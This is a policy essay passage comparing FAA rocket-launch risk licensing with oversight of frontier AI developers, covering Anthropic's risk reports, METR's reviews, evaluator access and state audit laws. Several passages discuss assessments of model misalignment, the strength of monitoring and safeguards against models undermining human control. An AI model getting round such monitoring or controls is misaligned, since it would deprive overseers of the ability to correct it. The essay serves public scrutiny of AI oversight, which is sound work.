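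The best reply is that people can often tell which of two risks is greater even when they can't measure either. Suppose model B solves every hacking task that model A solves and several more, and testers get past B's safeguards in one hour and A's in ten. B is very probably more dangerous, whether A's yearly risk is one in a million or one in a thousand, and shouldn't get looser conditions than A. The inspector needs only the test results to enforce that rule. Launch regulators also use judgments without numbers. When containment, flight abort and similar methods aren't enough, the operator must ensure that any condition that could kill or seriously injure the public is "extremely remote".

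This reply justifies using rankings to enforce a license, but not to decide what is acceptable. If B is more capable than A but has stronger safeguards, the tests may not show which is more dangerous. A ranking also can't show whether the safest model is safe enough, or how much risk 15 developers create together. To set a threshold, a regulator has to roughly estimate the danger at that threshold. It should publish the estimate with the threshold, even if no developer has to prove that it meets the number. Other experts could then challenge the estimate, and the regulator would know which thresholds to change when better evidence arrived.

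## Who would set the limit and check the estimate

For a rocket launch, the FAA sets the risk limit, the company estimates the risk, and the FAA checks the estimate. US developers of frontier AI mostly set their own limits and check their own compliance. Some outside evaluators now work inside these companies, but they can't block a release, and they don't publish enough for anyone else to recalculate the risk.

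### The division of labor

| Task | Rocket launch | Frontier AI in the United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable risk | FAA, after public comment | Developer |
| Estimating the risk | Launch company | Developer |
| Checking the estimate | FAA | Mostly evaluators that the developer invites |
| Deciding whether to go ahead | FAA | Developer |

The FAA can check a company's risk estimate by doing its own calculation. For the Orion test flight in 2014, its figure was higher than the companies'. The agency also publishes its limit and its guidance on methods, which is why a consultancy like ACTA could challenge the rounding rule in public. Outsiders see much less of the calculation for any one flight, so they depend on the FAA to check it properly.

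### The FAA's dual role

The space office must both protect the public and promote private launches, and critics argue that an office responsible for an industry's growth will be slow to restrict it. They can cite aviation as a precedent. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996 and killed 110 people, Congress rewrote the FAA's aviation mandate to put safety ahead of promotion, but it did not change the launch mandate. Some recent decisions also fit the criticism. As launches multiplied, the FAA halted its expert panel on debris and dropped its cap on exposed flights.

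Defenders of the FAA's duty to promote launches can cite the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2006 it found no evidence that promoting launches had interfered with the FAA's safety work, though it warned that conflicts could arise as the industry grew. The duty may also keep the FAA from refusing too many launches, since people blame a regulator for an accident it allowed but rarely for a useful launch it prevented.

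A fixed number limits the damage this conflict can do, because officials can't quietly approve a launch at ten times the limit. They have more freedom when they judge a company's methods or grant a waiver. An AI law could avoid the problem by making a different agency responsible for promoting the industry.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is among the most detailed assessments a developer has written of its own models. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

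Anthropic supports this rating with eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing. Another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have this flaw.

Readers can't turn such words into an agreed probability. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, while another takes them to mean 10% and 50%. The first calculates a 0.3% chance that a model has the flaw and the safeguards would fail (1% × 30%), and the second calculates 5% (10% × 50%). Both followed the argument, but their results differ by a factor of about 17.

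METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they suspected that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

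METR's reason for agreeing is like calling a launch safe because the rocket is too small to reach a town, without having shown that the abort system works. That conclusion no longer holds once the company builds a bigger rocket. METR's conclusion would likewise have to be checked again for a more capable model, and AI developers release more capable models several times a year.

METR had reached a similar conclusion before. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from AI automating research and development as very low. That rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if the 16 were a random sample and had all given the same answer, about one in six of the staff could still have disagreed. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably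 have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence.

In these reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic's staff may judge risk better than they explain it. But METR relied partly on general knowledge of what current models can't do, and that knowledge will be less reassuring about future models.

Anthropic can also change the standard it measures itself against, whereas a launch company can't change the casualty limit it has to meet. Between the two risk reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, though the new thresholds may be better.

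Some errors in a risk estimate concern facts that an outsider with enough access could easily check. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic itself. Any risk estimate that assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong.

### Access for outside evaluators

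Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, although it didn't require any redactions. The terms have since changed. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't block the team's conclusions but can require it to remove some sensitive information.

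Those redactions can be extensive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered and describe the missing evidence in general terms. METR's staff could redo some of Anthropic's calculations, but readers of the report could not.

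OpenAI has previously coordinated outside tests of its models, for example of GPT-5's hacking and laboratory planning skills. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the company's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These terms don't guarantee that an outsider gets the information needed to estimate a probability of harm.

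Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

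METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. It has also published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it sees. But Gyges is right that METR has less authority than an FAA official, who can stop a launch, while METR can only publish its concerns.

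### Audit and reporting duties

The White House has a voluntary accord with six AI companies and announced deadlines on December 3. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists them. Three states have binding laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the deadlines for reporting incidents.

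| Duty | Date | Could an outsider recompute a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Accord: hire an external auditor | By December 31, 2026 | No, because the auditor only has to monitor safety |
| Accord: have minimum standards for internal controls | By January 31, 2027 | No, because the standards concern controls, not the size of the risk |
| Illinois: yearly independent audit | From 2028 | No, unless the auditor also publishes an estimate and its inputs |
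| California: report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force | No, but the reports would help |
| New York: report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 | No, but the reports would help |

The accord's signatories also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. SpaceX, a signatory that develops both rockets and AI models, needs a risk estimate and the FAA's permission to launch a rocket, but the accord requires neither for releasing a model.

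Incident reports come closest to the failure counts that launch analysts use. But ten incidents in a year would be a much higher failure rate for a developer whose agents carried out a million tasks than for one whose agents carried out a billion. A state could easily fix this by requiring developers to report each model's usage along with its incidents. Even then, the reports would mainly help estimate how likely the early steps of an accident are.

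### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding federal rules. In a 2026 essay, he compares AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but "capable of killing large numbers of people" if companies design or operate them badly. He proposes modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA and requiring technical testing of frontier models. The government could block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic published a regulatory framework with the essay and called for binding audits.

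Amodei is thinking of how the FAA approves aircraft, not how it licenses launches. A public AI model resembles an airliner more than a rocket because its developer can't keep it away from people, but the model has no parts with known failure rates.

The main argument for the proposal is that companies shouldn't judge themselves, and Amodei made it again in November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill and will control both houses of Congress from January, though the White House may resist. But Axios noted in June that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of protecting its own dominance. By December, the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges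 Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

Some people who want strict regulation distrust Anthropic's legislative work. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft later leaked. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that it would override parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record, including its support for state laws when regulation was unpopular. The wording of any law matters more than Anthropic's motives, because a right to block dangerous models protects nobody if the government must first prove a danger it cannot measure.

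### How a limit distorts the estimate

A company that needs an estimate below the limit has a reason to prefer assumptions that produce one, and it can do this without lying. Suppose a developer could estimate its model's risk in eight defensible ways. Each is as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors are independent and typically a factor of three. If the true risk is four times the limit, each method has about a 10% chance of producing an estimate that passes. A developer that tries all eight and submits the lowest estimate has about a 58% chance of passing.

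Anthropic has already reported a figure just under one of its own thresholds. One of its warning signs is AI doubling the speed of the company's research. In its public risk report, the company said research had sped up, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

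In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic would have reported 2 if it had rounded to one significant figure, as the FAA does.

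This isn't proof of manipulation, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and some honest estimates will always fall just below a threshold. But readers of the public version couldn't see how close the figure was to the threshold, and the company had an interest in which side it fell on.

This problem can be serious even with a regulator, as it was in aviation. In its safety analysis for the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds if new flight-control software malfunctioned. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. According to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing withheld that result from the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A law modeled on the FAA would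 have to avoid delegating so much of the checking to the company being licensed.

### Remedies

In the example with eight methods, a regulator that chose the method in advance would cut the chance of wrongly passing from 58% to 10%. But the fixed method may be a bad one. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A regulator could require one standard method, let developers submit others as well, and revise the standard every year.

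The regulator could also have a second team repeat the estimate without seeing the developer's answer. The federal launch ranges produced different estimates for the same Falcon 9 flight, and a similar gap between the two teams' results would show how uncertain the estimate is. The second team would need the raw inputs, including failed tests, or it would only repeat the developer's choices.

Publishing the assumptions would let many more people look for mistakes. Cotra, who works with METR, argues that companies' current safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and the public could judge how good the evaluators are. METR itself falls somewhat short of this. In a report on a security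 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it explained its methods but didn't release its prompts or code.

Anthropic objects that some information would help malicious actors or competitors. The first concern is strong for biology, where a detailed account of how an attack might succeed could help an attacker. There, the developer could publish the structure of the estimate and the range for each input, and show the details only to the regulator. Fear of competitors is a weaker reason for secrecy when the public would need the redacted evidence to judge a danger to itself.

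A regulator can also score a developer's past estimates. Suppose a developer estimates that each of 20 new safeguards has a 5% chance of failing within a month, and six fail. If the estimates were right and the failures were independent, the chance of six or more failing would be about 1 in 3,000.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so a lower score means more accurate estimates. The developer scores 0.27, while someone who had said 30% each time would have scored 0.21. The regulator could require a larger safety margin from developers with poor scores. No score can show whether an estimate of a catastrophe was right, but a developer that keeps underestimating common failures has probably underestimated rare ones too.

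### The case against giving a regulator this power

A regulator may know too little to use the power well. Developers understand their models better than any agency does, and they can pay far more for the people who could check them. Cotra thinks people are discussing auditing before the science is ready for it, and that investigators should first produce better evidence. If a regulator fixed a limit and a method now, companies might work to satisfy the method instead of finding out what is dangerous.

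Officials can also misuse their power to license. A government in a dispute with a developer, such as the one between Anthropic and the Department of War, could delay an approval to pressure the company. A government that considers the dangers exaggerated could approve every model, which would make risky ones look safe. Licensing also costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, which would help today's leading developers even if none of them intended it.

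These are good reasons to divide the power, but weaker reasons to leave everything to the developers, who know more but also have the most to gain from a low estimate. Congress could set the limit in law, an agency with no duty to promote AI could check the estimates, and courts could review the agency's refusals.

A regulator could also begin with a narrower power to refuse a license when a developer withholds the inputs to its estimate or leaves out results it knew about. Officials could use that power before anyone agrees on how much risk is acceptable. The power would have applied to Boeing's simulator test, and over a few years it would give the agency the records it needs to judge whether a numerical limit is workable.
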